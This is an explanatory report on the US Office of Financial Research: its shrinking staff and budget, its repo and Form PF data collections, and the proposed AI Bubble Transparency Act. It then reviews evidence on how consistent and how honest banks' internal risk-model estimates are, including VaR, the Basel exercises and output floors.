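The OFR's size has followed changes of administration. The table combines figures from the Treasury Department's *Budget in Brief* and similar summaries with later ones from the OFR's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*. Fiscal years end on 30 September. Staff are counted as full-time equivalents over the year, which can differ a lot from the headcount on the last day.

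| Fiscal year | Staff | Spending ($ million) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 194 | 84.7 | Treasury Department |
| 2016 | 208 | 94.9 | Treasury Department |
| 2017 | 219 | 89.2 | Treasury Department |
| 2019 | 105 | 59.9 | Treasury Department |
| 2020 | 102 | 63.1 | Treasury Department |
| 2021 | 111 | 70.5 | Office of Financial Research |
| 2022 | 119 | 76.7 | Office of Financial Research |
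| 2023 | 134 | 98.9 | Office of Financial Research |
| 2024 | 162 | 119.1 | Office of Financial Research |
| 2025 | 189 | 100.5 | Office of Financial Research |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | 85.5 | Office of Financial Research |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | 62.0 | Office of Financial Research |

Berner left in 2017, early in the first Trump administration. According to Kutler's *U.S. Treasury’s Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (2026), the office's workforce fell from 210 to 152 during fiscal 2018, and the Treasury cut another 40 positions soon afterwards. In 2019 the next director, Dino Falaschetti, told a House subcommittee that he wanted to hire again, up to about 150 people. The office had published only two working papers that year, according to Morning Consult's *Office of Financial Research Picks Up Hiring After Trump Cuts, Director Says* (2019). The staff grew again under the Biden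 administration.

In 2025 the House tried to defund the OFR by capping both the annual levy and the balance of the fund that pays for the OFR and the Council. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap would have been about $16 million, compared with combined planned spending of $136 million. Supporters of the cut argued that other agencies already did the OFR's work. More than 50 former officials and academics, including the former Federal Reserve chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, signed a letter defending the OFR. On 19 June the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill.

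The Treasury then did much of what the bill would have done. The OFR shrank from 205 employees in January 2025 to 109 at the end of September, mostly because people accepted offers to resign with several months' pay. On 2 March 2026 the Treasury gave notice of layoffs that would leave about 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). Current and former employees told the magazine that the data team was down to a few people. More than a quarter of the OFR's estimated spending for fiscal 2026 is for severance and other one-time costs of the cuts.

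The levy that funds the Office of Financial Research (OFR) did not protect it from cuts, because the President can appoint a director who wants a smaller office. No director has completed the six-year term, and the OFR has had no confirmed director since 2022. Congress has rarely asked for the annual testimony that the law requires.

### Regulations and agreements instead of subpoenas

The OFR had apparently never issued a subpoena by 2024, and its account of its work in fiscal 2025 mentions none. The main reason is that a subpoena forces one firm to hand over data that officials already know they want, whereas the OFR usually lacked data on a whole market and wanted it every day. The Director must also make a new written finding for each subpoena.

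Other agencies often already held the data the OFR needed, but its subpoena power does not cover their files, so it had to negotiate. According to a person who spoke to Reuters, the OFR took nearly two years to get the Federal Reserve's data on overnight repo loans. The Federal Reserve required a written agreement on how the data would be safeguarded.

The OFR was sometimes slow to request data. Congress had told it to assess the Federal Reserve's stress tests of large banks, and in August 2013 its advisory panel urged the office to do whatever was necessary to get the data. Months later, Berner said he planned to seek an agreement, but the OFR had still not made a formal request.

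Politics also discouraged the use of compulsory powers. *Saved by the Byrd?*, an article in Risk.net, describes the OFR as Washington's "premier data-grabber" and says the financial world dislikes it for that. Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the crisis, and the economist Lawrence Goodman wanted Congress to restructure the office instead of closing it, but their *A Government Agency Worth Saving* (2025) argues that it should get "unfettered access" to other agencies' data and does not need to subpoena private firms.

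The advice that agencies share data fits Lehman, where two agencies each had part of the information, but not the bilateral repo market, where no agency had the data.

### The repo collections

The US repo market has three main parts. In tri-party repo, a bank looks after the collateral for both sides, and the Federal Reserve could get data from that bank. In centrally cleared repo, a clearing house stands between the borrower and the lender and guarantees the deal to both. In non-centrally cleared bilateral repo, where hedge funds borrow heavily, two firms deal directly with each other and no third party has a record.

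The OFR began with a voluntary pilot, run with the Federal Reserve in early 2015, in which dealers from nine bank holding companies reported their bilateral deals on three days. The pilot showed that dealers could supply the data, but three days of data cannot show how a market behaves under stress, and dealers with something to hide could decline to take part.

The OFR's first permanent repo collection covered centrally cleared deals. A regulation issued in February 2019 requires any clearing house with at least $50 billion of open repo deals to report them daily. In practice the rule applied to one company, the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation. The OFR, which then had only about 105 staff, obtained the deals of all the clearing house's members without making each of them fill in a new form. The data also became useful to the firms that supplied it, because, as Brookings' *What is the Office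 of Financial Research?* explains, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses it to help calculate the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, the benchmark that replaced LIBOR after banks had manipulated it.

Direct deals had no clearing house to report them, so the OFR had to ask the firms for data, and it ran a second voluntary pilot in 2022. *Why Is So Much Repo Not Centrally Cleared?* (Hempel, Kahn, Mann and Paddrik, 2023) reports that more than 70% of the lending against Treasury bonds in the pilot data had a haircut of zero. A haircut is the gap between the value of the collateral and the size of the loan. With a haircut of 2%, a fund that pledges bonds worth 100 can borrow 98. With a haircut of zero it can borrow the full 100, so in theory it can keep buying and pledging bonds with almost no money of its own. The figure overstates the danger somewhat, because a dealer may protect itself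 by demanding collateral against a client's whole set of trades instead of each loan.

On 5 January 2023, the Office of Financial Research (OFR) proposed a regulation to collect daily data on every such deal, according to its *Press Releases* page. It issued the final version in May 2024. Securities dealers with at least $10 billion of outstanding deals began reporting in December 2024, and other large financial companies followed in April 2025. Brookings dates the collection to 2022, the year of the pilot, while the OFR's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* dates it to December 2024.

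The OFR estimates that the new data let officials see more than $5 trillion of repo on top of the roughly $7 trillion they could already see. Before that, they could not see more than two-fifths of the market by value. If the five banks in the earlier example were all covered dealers and lent through repo, officials could now see by the next business day that the fund owed 40. They would still miss loans from banks abroad that do not have to report, and bets placed through swaps, which is how Archegos built its positions.

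### Identifiers and shared data

Before 2012, firms and agencies used their own codes for companies, and a computer adding up loans could easily count one borrower as two if its name was spelled two ways. The OFR led the American effort to replace these codes with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code unique to each company. Arthur Small, an economist who had campaigned for the office, told Reuters that the LEI would probably not exist without the OFR.

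Private organisations issue legal entity identifiers (LEIs), and an international committee of regulators oversees the system. The number ever issued rose from about 2 million in fiscal 2021 to 3.1 million in fiscal 2025. A manager can run several legally separate funds, each with its own LEI, so officials also need to know who controls each one. Firms have to renew an LEI every year to keep it current, and many let it lapse once no rule requires them to renew.

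Whether firms get a code depends largely on whether regulators write it into their rules. According to the OFR, regulations adopted financial data standards seven times in fiscal 2024 and zero times in fiscal 2025. The OFR attributes the lack of adoptions in 2025 to the administration's deregulation policy.

In 2023 the Office of Financial Research (OFR) also tried to make data sharing easier by launching the Joint Analysis Data Environment (JADE), a secure online platform where all the Council's member agencies could analyse the same data with the same software, without sending each other copies of sensitive files. The OFR's *Strategic Plan FY25-26* relied on JADE and the bilateral repo data for many of its goals. The OFR shut JADE down in fiscal 2025 but kept the data and its internal analysis system.

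### Form PF

Form PF collects information from the borrower's side. It is a confidential report on private funds, such as hedge funds and private equity funds, which take money mainly from wealthy or professional investors. Congress called for it in the Dodd-Frank Act, and the SEC and the CFTC adopted it in 2011. The firm that manages a fund, known as its adviser, must file if it is registered with the SEC and manages at least $150 million in private funds. Most advisers file once a year. Those with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds file every quarter and provide far more detail.

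All advisers report each fund's size, borrowing and performance. The larger ones also report what their big hedge funds own, how fast they could sell it, and how soon investors and lenders could take their money back. As first adopted, the form also made advisers name any creditor to which a fund owed a sum equal to at least 5% of its own money. The fund with five lenders owes each of them a sum equal to 80% of its own money, so a single filing would have named all five. Officials can also compare the adviser's reports with the banks' reports, which matters when a fund lies to its banks, as Archegos did.

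Earlier studies of hedge funds used commercial databases that funds join voluntarily, often to attract investors. *The Hedge Fund Industry Is Bigger (and Has Performed Better) Than You Think* (Barth, Joenväärä, Kauppila and Wermers, 2020) added data from the confidential filings and estimated that hedge funds worldwide managed at least $5 trillion in 2016, over 40% more than the highest previous estimate. Successful funds that don't need new investors have little reason to join a database, so the voluntary data misstated both the industry's size and its performance.

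Barth, Hammond and Monin (2020) found in *Leverage and Risk in Hedge Funds* that hedge funds that borrowed more tended to hold safer assets. A regulator who ranked funds only by leverage would therefore pick out many that were not the riskiest.

Form PF data also helped explain the Treasury market panic of March 2020, though only afterwards. In *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility*, Kruttli, Monin, Petrasek and Watugala found that hedge funds' Treasury positions, long and short combined, had doubled in two years to $2.4 trillion by February 2020. In March the average fund in that market cut its positions by almost 20%, although its repo lenders had hardly pulled back. An official with only the lenders' data would have seen little change in the loans and might have missed the selling.

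To make the form more useful in a crisis, the SEC has since December 2023 required large hedge fund advisers to report certain events within 72 hours. These include a loss of 20% of a fund's value over ten business days, a very large demand for collateral and a failure to meet such a demand. The SEC first proposed a deadline of one business day but relaxed it after the industry objected.

In February 2024 the SEC and the CFTC adopted a second set of changes, which required more detail on each large fund's positions, borrowing and counterparties. The agencies postponed the date for advisers to comply from March 2025 to June 2025, then to October 2025, and then to October 2026. The postponements gave firms more time to build their systems and new officials a chance to reconsider the rule, but they also left regulators with the old form for more than eighteen months longer than planned.

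### The cost to firms

Firms have reasonable objections to these reporting requirements. When the SEC adopted Form PF in 2011, it estimated that a large hedge fund adviser would need about 300 hours to prepare its first filing. Other agencies' forms contain similar questions with slightly different definitions, so a firm may have to calculate the same thing several ways. Hedge fund groups complained that emergency reports would be due when a fund's staff were busiest trying to save it, and that many reports would concern losses that threatened nobody else.

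Some firms worry more about leaks than about cost, because a database of every large position would attract hackers. Critics of the OFR raised this risk, but Kutler notes that the office has never had a data breach. In 2025, however, the OCC disclosed that hackers had been reading its officials' emails, some of which contained sensitive information about banks. JPMorgan and BNY reportedly stopped sending the OCC some material electronically for a while. A breach at one agency can make firms less willing to give information to any of them.

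The strongest reply is about duplicated reporting, which common formats and shared data would reduce. Cutting the OFR's staff makes that reduction harder. Lawmakers can also reduce the burden by choosing carefully whom to ask, as the OFR did when it got a whole market's data from one clearing house.

The remaining burden on firms is harder to dismiss. Firms can count the hours they spend reporting, but nobody can calculate the main benefit of a collection, which is to make a crisis less likely or less severe. There is some support for the claim that the OFR only repeats other agencies' work. The Congressional Research Service found that academics and other agencies produce similar research, and that others could reproduce many of the OFR's risk measures. But if the OFR closed, the bilateral repo collection would continue only if another agency had the legal authority to take it over and did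 so.

### Designation and its effect on data

Designation, which puts a nonbank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, is the Council's most important power. The four firms it chose were AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential that September and MetLife in December 2014. They left in different ways:

- GE Capital sold $272 billion of assets, cut its short-term borrowing by 86%, and left in June 2016.
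- MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal court ruled that its designation was arbitrary.
- The Council released AIG in 2017.
- The Council released Prudential in 2018, although its assets had grown since its designation.

The Federal Reserve never finished the special rules it was supposed to apply to the four firms. There is no public record that the Council has begun the process for any other firm since 2014. In 2017 the Council cut its staffing target from 36 to 18, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

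The Council's guidance on how it chooses firms has changed with each administration. Under the 2012 version, the Council screened firms using simple measures of size and borrowing, then sent detailed requests for information to the few that remained. In 2019 it made designation a last resort and required a cost-benefit analysis. In 2023 it dropped both requirements. It announced a review of the 2023 version in September 2025, and new guidance followed in 2026.

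These reversals affect information as well as regulation. When the Council stopped considering firms for designation, the OFR lost one of its main reasons to question individual firms. The threat of designation also gives firms a motive to resist questions asked before any decision, as the asset managers' hostility to the OFR's study suggests. Answering under the repo regulations carried no such threat, and those regulations remain in force.

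### Judging the OFR by its record

Bair and Goodman, who wanted to save the OFR, still concluded that it had not met its original purpose. It did not warn regulators of the disruptions in the Treasury and repo markets or of the bank failures of 2023. Its staffing history weakens the defence that it had too few people. It had 102 staff in fiscal 2020 and 134 in fiscal 2023, well below its earlier peak, but in 2017, when it had 219 staff and had existed for seven years, it still had no permanent repo collection. It adopted its first one in 2019, after the Treasury had cut the staff by half.

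The 2023 bank failures also show that a warning may not lead to action. The Council's 2022 annual report included a box on page 38 about the risk that rising interest rates posed to banks. The Congressional Research Service observes that regulators took no public action until the banks failed the next spring. The report listed so many dangers that readers had little reason to act on that one.

There is only one OFR, so nobody can compare it with an otherwise identical office that had a protected director, better pay or a cooperative SEC. Its history still shows that a levy on banks does not by itself protect a monitoring body from a hostile administration, and that a small office can make a market of several trillion dollars visible. It cannot show that the same design would work elsewhere, or how the OFR would have performed if it had kept its staff.

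*Resurrecting the OFR* (2022), a law journal article, proposed turning the OFR into a hub of climate, computer and data science expertise for all the financial regulators. The hub would rely less on compelling firms to provide information, but it would need specialists, whom the OFR has struggled to hire and keep.

### The AI Bubble Transparency Act

In June 2026 two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, proposed using the OFR's powers much more forcefully. Their *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (S. 4743) responds to the fear that investors and lenders have put too much money into AI. It would give the OFR's Director 180 days from enactment to order all financial companies to report their loans to and investments in companies that support AI, including chip makers, data centres, cloud providers and AI model developers.

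For each loan, a lender would report the size, interest rate, term, collateral and borrower. The Director could exempt small companies, including banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and companies with less than $500 million of AI exposure. If a firm failed to report, the Director would have to use the subpoena power, which is optional under present law.

The Treasury Secretary, who chairs the Council, would have to publish a report within a year of enactment. It would cover how large and interconnected the exposures are, how a fall in AI investments could spread, and how far companies are exposed indirectly, for example when a bank lends to a fund that lends to a data centre. The Council would also have to make formal recommendations to its member agencies and Congress. It has made such recommendations to the agencies only once, in 2012, on money market funds.

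The design suits the problem of the fund with five lenders, because every large lender would answer the same questions and name the borrower. The question about each borrower's total debt, including debt kept off its balance sheet, is less useful, because the five banks in the example got that figure wrong. Officials would do better to add up the loans themselves. They would also have to decide how to treat a large cloud company that borrows for many purposes, because counting all its debt would overstate the system's exposure to AI.

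The timetable looks very tight. If the Director used the full 180 days to issue the order, about six months would remain to collect, check and analyse the data and publish the findings. After two pilots, the bilateral repo collection took 23 months from the proposal to the first reports. The bill does not exempt the order from clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which could take up much of the first 180 days.

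The bill would also require the Director to give the leaders of the two congressional banking committees all the data, unredacted. This would let Congress check the Council's conclusions, but firms would worry about leaks, and some might test the subpoena in court for the first time. The OFR's fiscal 2027 budget provides for ten people in its Data Center.

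## Tests of the risk figures that firms report

The OFR's repo collections cover facts that a firm can look up, such as the size of a loan and its collateral. Supervisors also require banks to report estimates of how much they could lose, which the largest banks calculate with their own risk models. Nobody can look up the correct estimate, and a low one saves the bank money. Supervisors have tested the estimates by giving many banks the same portfolio to assess. Economists have compared the estimates with what other banks reported about the same borrower and with the losses that followed.

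### How banks came to set capital with their own models

A bank's capital is roughly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international minimum, which takes effect in a country only when that country adopts it. Under the Committee's first accord, in 1988, banks sorted their assets into a few broad categories, each with a fixed risk weight, and held capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. An ordinary company loan of 100 had a weight of 100% and so required capital of 8, while a home mortgage of 100 had a weight of 50% and required 4.

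These weights were easy to check but crude. A loan to a solid company required the same capital as a loan to a struggling one, which paid more interest, so the rules favoured lending to the struggling one. In 1996 the committee added a requirement for capital against trading losses and let banks with approved models calculate the amount themselves. The second accord, Basel II, extended this approach to loans in 2004. The slides for Plosser and Santos's *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* explain that, under this approach, a loan's risk weight depends on the bank's own estimates of how likely the borrower is to default, what share of the loan the bank would then lose, and how much the borrower would owe at default. According to Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements*, nearly all banks instead use standard weights that the authorities set, because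 building the models costs too much.

The argument for internal models is that a bank knows its borrowers better than any regulator does. But the bank also has a reason to understate its risks. Mariathasan and Merrouche point out in *Capital adequacy and hidden risk* that doing so can lower its funding costs, because shareholders' money usually costs a bank more than borrowed money.

### Value at risk

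The standard measure of trading risk from 1996 was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period. A 99% one-day VaR is the loss that the portfolio should exceed on one trading day in a hundred.

For example, a bank might hold a portfolio of 100 million and estimate that its daily returns have a standard deviation, or volatility, of 1%. If the returns follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, they fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below zero on 1% of days, so the VaR is 2.33 million. If the bank instead estimates the volatility of the same portfolio at 2.5%, the VaR is 5.83 million.

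The difference matters because the rules based capital requirements on VaR. They required a ten-day figure, which banks usually got by multiplying the one-day figure by the square root of ten, about 3.16. Supervisors then applied a multiplier of at least 3. The lower volatility estimate leads to a capital requirement of about 22 million and the higher one to about 55 million, before other charges.

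VaR also doesn't measure how large the loss is on the one day in a hundred when losses exceed it. Two portfolios could both have a VaR of 2.33 million, even if one would lose 3 million on that day and the other 60 million.

Supervisors can backtest a VaR by counting the days when the bank lost more than that figure. Losses should exceed a sound 99% VaR on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. Under the 1996 rules, the multiplier rose in steps from 3 to 4 if losses exceeded the VaR on more than four days. Backtesting catches large errors quickly. If the true volatility is 2.5% and the bank uses 1%, its losses will exceed its VaR of 2.33 million on about 44 days a year. Small errors are much harder to catch. If the bank uses 1% and the true volatility is 1.2%, its losses will exceed the VaR on six or seven days in an average year, but in about one year in five they will do so on four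 days or fewer and the multiplier will stay at 3.

### The same portfolio at seventeen banks

In June 2013, 17 large banks in nine countries ran the same hypothetical portfolios through their own models for two weeks. According to the second report on market risk in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the capital the models implied for one diversified portfolio ranged from €8.6 million to €18.5 million. For a broader portfolio that added complex products, it ranged from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, so the most cautious bank would have held about three times as much capital as the least cautious. Most banks were closer together, and the standard deviation was about a quarter of the average.

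The committee sent supervisors to six of the banks to find out why the figures differed. Much of the variation came from choices that the Basel rules left to banks, such as how many years of market data to use and how to combine the general movements of a market with those of a single security. When the committee recalculated the figures using the same data period and the same methods for converting to ten days and finding the 1% threshold, the variation fell by about a third. The rest came from differences in how the banks reconstructed what each portfolio would have gained or lost on past days.

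The banks also disagreed about diversification, the reduction in risk that comes from holding positions that rarely lose money on the same day. For the broadest portfolio, their estimates of the reduction ranged from 60% to 87%. If the separate positions had VaRs that added up to 100, one bank would have reported 40 for the whole portfolio and another 13.

The comparison was hardest for a group of old securitisation positions. Ten of the banks assessed these positions, and most of those banks were winding them down. The rules set a floor under the modelled capital for the positions, but the banks used their own loan models to calculate the floor. The floor varied more from bank to bank than any other measure of the same positions. The committee concluded that a floor may not reduce the variation if it is calculated from modelled inputs.

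The committee did not try to judge which bank was right, and it warned against using the results to infer how much real capital figures vary. For example, the floor applied in only 4 of 68 test cases, but four of the ten banks said it applied to their actual holdings. No bank's capital requirement depended on the imaginary portfolios, so the results show how much approved models can disagree when no bank gains directly from a low figure. Some disagreement is useful, because banks that all used the same model might all sell at the same time.

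Loans account for more of the variation in banks' risk-weighted assets than trading does. In July 2013 the Basel Committee estimated that credit risk accounted for 77% of the variation between major banks. Up to three-quarters of the variation in credit risk weights reflected real differences in the banks' assets. To isolate the rest, the Committee had 32 banks rate the same governments, banks and companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. For 22 banks, the differences would have moved a capital ratio of 10% by no more than one percentage point, but for the outliers they could have moved it by up to two points in either direction. Borrowers of this kind rarely default, so the banks had little data on which to base their estimates.

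A monitoring body could therefore learn a lot from these ratings about which borrowers lenders consider riskiest. If it added up the expected losses, however, the total would depend heavily on which banks had supplied the estimates. When the Basel Committee announced *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013), the committee's chairman, Stefan Ingves, said that national supervisors were already using the results to press for more consistency.

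### Disagreement in a crisis

The hypothetical portfolios tested banks in a single fortnight. In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) measured how much the results of standard methods differed over four decades. They applied the six VaR methods they considered most common to the previous 1,000 days of prices and divided the highest result by the lowest. A ratio of 1 means that all six methods gave the same result. The table shows the average ratio for the whole period and the highest daily ratio during four episodes.

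| Period | S&P 500 share index | JPMorgan shares |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 1974–2012 | 1.76 | 1.88 |
| 2001 recession | 2.02 | 2.31 |
| LTCM crisis, 1998 | 4.73 | 3.33 |
| 2007–09 crisis | 6.74 | 6.90 |
| 1987 crash | 9.52 | 10.38 |

The methods differ mainly in how they use past data. Suppose the portfolio of 100 million has had a daily volatility of 1% for 980 days and 4% for the last 20. A method that gives all 1,000 days equal weight produces a volatility of 1.14% and a VaR of 2.66 million. A method that uses only the last 20 days produces a VaR of 9.32 million, three and a half times as much. Both calculations are done correctly. Which estimate is better depends on whether the turbulence lasts, which cannot be determined from past prices.

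Regulators cannot solve the problem by choosing the most cautious method, because none of the six always gave the highest figure. They also cannot easily find the best one by backtesting, because there have been too few crises to test against. Danielsson and colleagues also object that all six methods treat shocks as if they came from outside the market. In a crisis, firms' own reactions cause much of the damage, as when the fund with five lenders has to sell into a falling market. The price history from before the sale does not reflect that damage.

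The ratio compares only the two most extreme results, so a single outlying method can make it very high. It also doesn't measure accuracy, since all six methods could agree and still be wrong. But it is consistent with the Basel results, in which the figures for shares and commodities varied more in 2013 than in the first exercise, possibly because those markets had become more volatile. Officials who collected every bank's VaR would find the figures hardest to compare in volatile markets, when they most needed them.

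### Signs that banks shade their estimates

Honest mistakes in banks' risk figures should go in both directions, but if banks understate their risks so they can hold less capital, the figures should tend to be too low, especially at the banks with the most to gain. Economists have looked for this pattern in several datasets.

German banks moved their loans to their own risk models in stages, which allowed Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, to compare loans under the new approach with loans under the old one. They also used records of individual loans to check the banks' estimates against actual defaults. A 2014 version of the paper reports that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had estimated. For 1,000 loans with an estimated default rate of 1%, that means 15 to 20 defaults instead of 10.

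Loans that banks made under the new approach defaulted more often than others, yet had lower risk weights. The 2008 crisis does not easily explain this difference, although it pushed defaults above most forecasts. The banks also charged more interest on these loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about risk missing from the reported figures. The 2022 version adds that the understatement was greater at banks that stood to gain more from it, and that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones.

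In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan, and each estimates separately how likely the borrower is to default. Plosser and Santos compared these estimates in *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*. Because the borrower is the same, safer customers cannot explain a bank's lower figure. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The pattern remained when the economists allowed for fixed differences between banks, so it does not come only from some banks always estimating lower risk than others. Across a whole portfolio, the gap in estimated default probability reached one percentage point, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by as much as a third, for example from 10% to 13.3%.

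The later version, Plosser and Santos's *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, also compares the estimates with loan prices. Estimates from banks with little capital explained less of the interest on the loans, so they were less informative as well as lower. A regulator therefore could not correct them by adding a fixed amount.

Most disagreement between banks about the risk of shared loans probably has innocent causes. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks often gave very different risk estimates for the same loan, but only a few were consistently higher or lower than the others. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, used confidential Federal Reserve data and found that borrowers paid more interest when lenders disagreed more about their risk. Lenders seem to treat the disagreement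 as a sign of real uncertainty. Incentives could still push some banks' figures down at particular times, as Plosser and Santos describe.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, used banks' own backtests to check the trading risk they reported. If a 99% value-at-risk (VaR) figure is sound, losses should exceed it on fewer than one day per quarter on average. Among US, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013, they found that losses exceeded VaR more often in the quarter after a bank's equity fell. In a first draft, they estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in equity led to three times as many of these failures, but the abstract of the published version says only that there were substantially more.

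A poor model could also cause these failures without any intent to mislead. To separate the two explanations, the economists used a point in the Basel rules where the expected gain from under-reporting changes abruptly. The results supported the incentive explanation. Under-reporting was especially large when systemic risk was high and at banks with large trading operations, the times and firms that a monitoring body would care about most.

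Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of basel risk-weights*, covered the most countries but had less detailed data. They followed 115 banks that eventually won approval for their own loan models, in 21 mostly rich OECD countries. After approval, the banks' risk-weighted assets fell as a share of total assets. Some decline is unsurprising, since banks with safe loans have the most reason to apply. But Mariathasan and Merrouche still found a decline after allowing for the mix of assets, and they argue that neither modelling choices nor better measurement can fully explain it. The decline was greatest at weakly capitalised banks. This evidence is less direct than the German and American comparisons because it does not show how individual loans turned out.

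An earlier paper, *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, examined bank failures between 2007 and 2010. Among banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted capital ratio predicted failure better than the plain ratio of capital to assets when the risk of a crisis was low, but the plain ratio was more reliable when the risk was high. Plain leverage figures are harder to manipulate, but they can also mislead, as the Form PF data on hedge funds showed.

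None of these economists could observe what bankers intended, and an improved model is often hard to tell from a convenient one. In early 2012 JPMorgan changed the VaR model of its chief investment office, which managed the bank's spare cash, and reported a VaR of $67 million. After large losses on credit derivatives came to light, the bank went back to its 2011 method and restated the figure as $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. Both announcements described the positions in the same words, so readers could not tell from the description that the method had changed. The losses eventually exceeded $6 billion.

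### Measures of risk to the whole system

VaR measures the risk to one firm's own holdings. Economists have adapted it to study how much a firm matters to the rest of the financial system. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole system when a particular firm is in distress, meaning that the firm's losses have reached its own VaR. Suppose the system's VaR is 3% of its value when bank A is in its normal state and 5% when bank A is in distress. The two-percentage-point difference indicates how closely trouble at A is associated with trouble elsewhere. The figures for bank B might be 3% and 3.5%, even if A and B have the same VaR. A is not necessarily the cause of the trouble, because a general panic could hurt both A and the system.

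Danielsson and colleagues found that this difference moves almost exactly in step with the firm's ordinary VaR over time. This happens because the usual calculation multiplies the firm's VaR by a number that stays fixed for that firm. CoVaR may still help officials compare firms, but following it from month to month adds little to following VaR, and it has the same weaknesses in a crisis.

SRISK estimates how much capital a firm would lack if a crisis struck. Take a firm with debt of 900 and shares worth 100, and suppose that regulators want capital equal to 8% of assets. The firm now needs 80, so it has 20 to spare. If its shares would lose 50% of their value in a crisis, the calculation is as follows:

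1. The shares fall to 50, while the debt stays at 900.
2. The firm's assets are now worth 950.
3. It needs capital of 8% of 950, which is 76.
4. It has 50, so its SRISK is 26.

Adding up the shortfalls of all the firms that have one gives a rough estimate of what a rescue might cost. The result depends heavily on the estimated fall in the share price, which economists derive from how the shares moved in past market falls. That estimate is uncertain, and doubling it from 30% to 60% raises the shortfall from 7.6 to 35.2.

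Officials can calculate SRISK and CoVaR, and update them daily, without compelling firms to provide information, because both measures can rely on share prices and published accounts. But the standard calculations only work for firms with traded shares, so they miss firms such as the hedge fund LTCM and the family office Archegos. Share prices also reflect only what investors know, and few investors in 2006 knew how much credit protection AIG had sold.

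In *Systemic Risk Measures*, Acharya, Brunnermeier and Pierret (2025) ran the longest test of whether such measures give early warning. They used historical accounts and jumps in the extra interest that companies paid on their bonds to identify periods of stress in the United States from 1895 to 2023, including the Panic of 1907 and the bank failures of 2023. They calculated the measures from financial firms' share prices before each period began. Firms with higher measured risk tended to have worse outcomes, including lower lending and profits and more bank failures. The measures were more informative in severe episodes and contained information that balance sheets did not.

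The measures were much better at ranking firms than at predicting how bad the overall damage would be. In their 2024 slides, Acharya and colleagues say that the goal is to rank how vulnerable banks would be in a crisis, not to predict the next one. An official in 2006 could have used such a ranking to decide which firms to question, but could not have learned from it that a crisis was about a year away. Acharya and Brunnermeier helped to create some of the measures, so a test by economists with no stake in them would be more persuasive. Still, a free and reasonably good ranking is useful to an office with few staff, as long as its staff do not treat a low score as proof of safety.

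### Floors and guidance

Supervisors have responded partly by giving banks fewer choices. In October 2013 the Basel Committee proposed to fix several modelling assumptions, limit the benefit from diversification and replace VaR with expected shortfall, which is the average loss on the worst days. For a portfolio of 100 million with 1% volatility, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days is 2.34 million, almost the same as its 99% VaR. For a portfolio that rarely loses money but can lose a great deal, expected shortfall may be much larger than VaR, which makes such a portfolio look safe.

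When Danielsson and colleagues applied the proposal to their six methods, the average ratio for the S&P 500 rose from 1.76 to 2.63. Most of the increase came from the plan to estimate risk from overlapping ten-day periods, and little came from expected shortfall itself. Because the periods overlapped, a single day of heavy losses appeared in ten observations and distorted the methods' estimates in different ways.

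The committee agreed on a broader limit, the output floor, in December 2017. A bank that uses its own models must count its total risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. A bank whose assets require capital of 80 under the standard weights and 40 under its models must therefore hold 58. Reporting even lower risk would not reduce its requirement further, so the floor removes the incentive to understate risk beyond that point. However, a bank whose honest estimate is 70 can still reduce its requirement by 12 by reporting 58. Unlike the floor for old securitisations, the output floor does not depend on the banks' own estimates of default.

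The floor also penalises banks whose assets really are very safe. The consultancy FedFin expected an earlier proposal for a floor to reduce gaming and make figures more comparable, but also to widen the gap between a bank's actual risk and its required capital. It thought banks would probably cut back on some low-risk assets as a result. The EU began to phase in the output floor in 2025. In the United States, section 171 of the Dodd-Frank Act already stops large banks from using models to go below the generally applicable capital requirements. US regulators proposed a new package of capital rules in March 2026, as the law firm Simpson Thacher notes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

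Supervisors can also make banks test their own models properly. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance, known by its Federal Reserve number SR 11-7, that called for "effective challenge", meaning that people with enough skill and independence from a model's developers should question its logic, check its data and compare its results with what happened. The guidance covered risk models of every kind, including those that do not affect capital.

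The model risk management guidance that replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve. It excludes generative and agentic AI but still applies to other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. Ignoring it will not lead to "supervisory criticism", according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

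Even under the older guidance, Silicon Valley Bank changed its assumptions about deposits in 2022 and made its interest-rate risk look smaller. An examiner who found the same thing today could still object to the bank's risk, but apparently not to its departure from that guidance. A monitoring body that collects banks' estimates therefore has less reason to assume that someone else has already challenged the models behind them.

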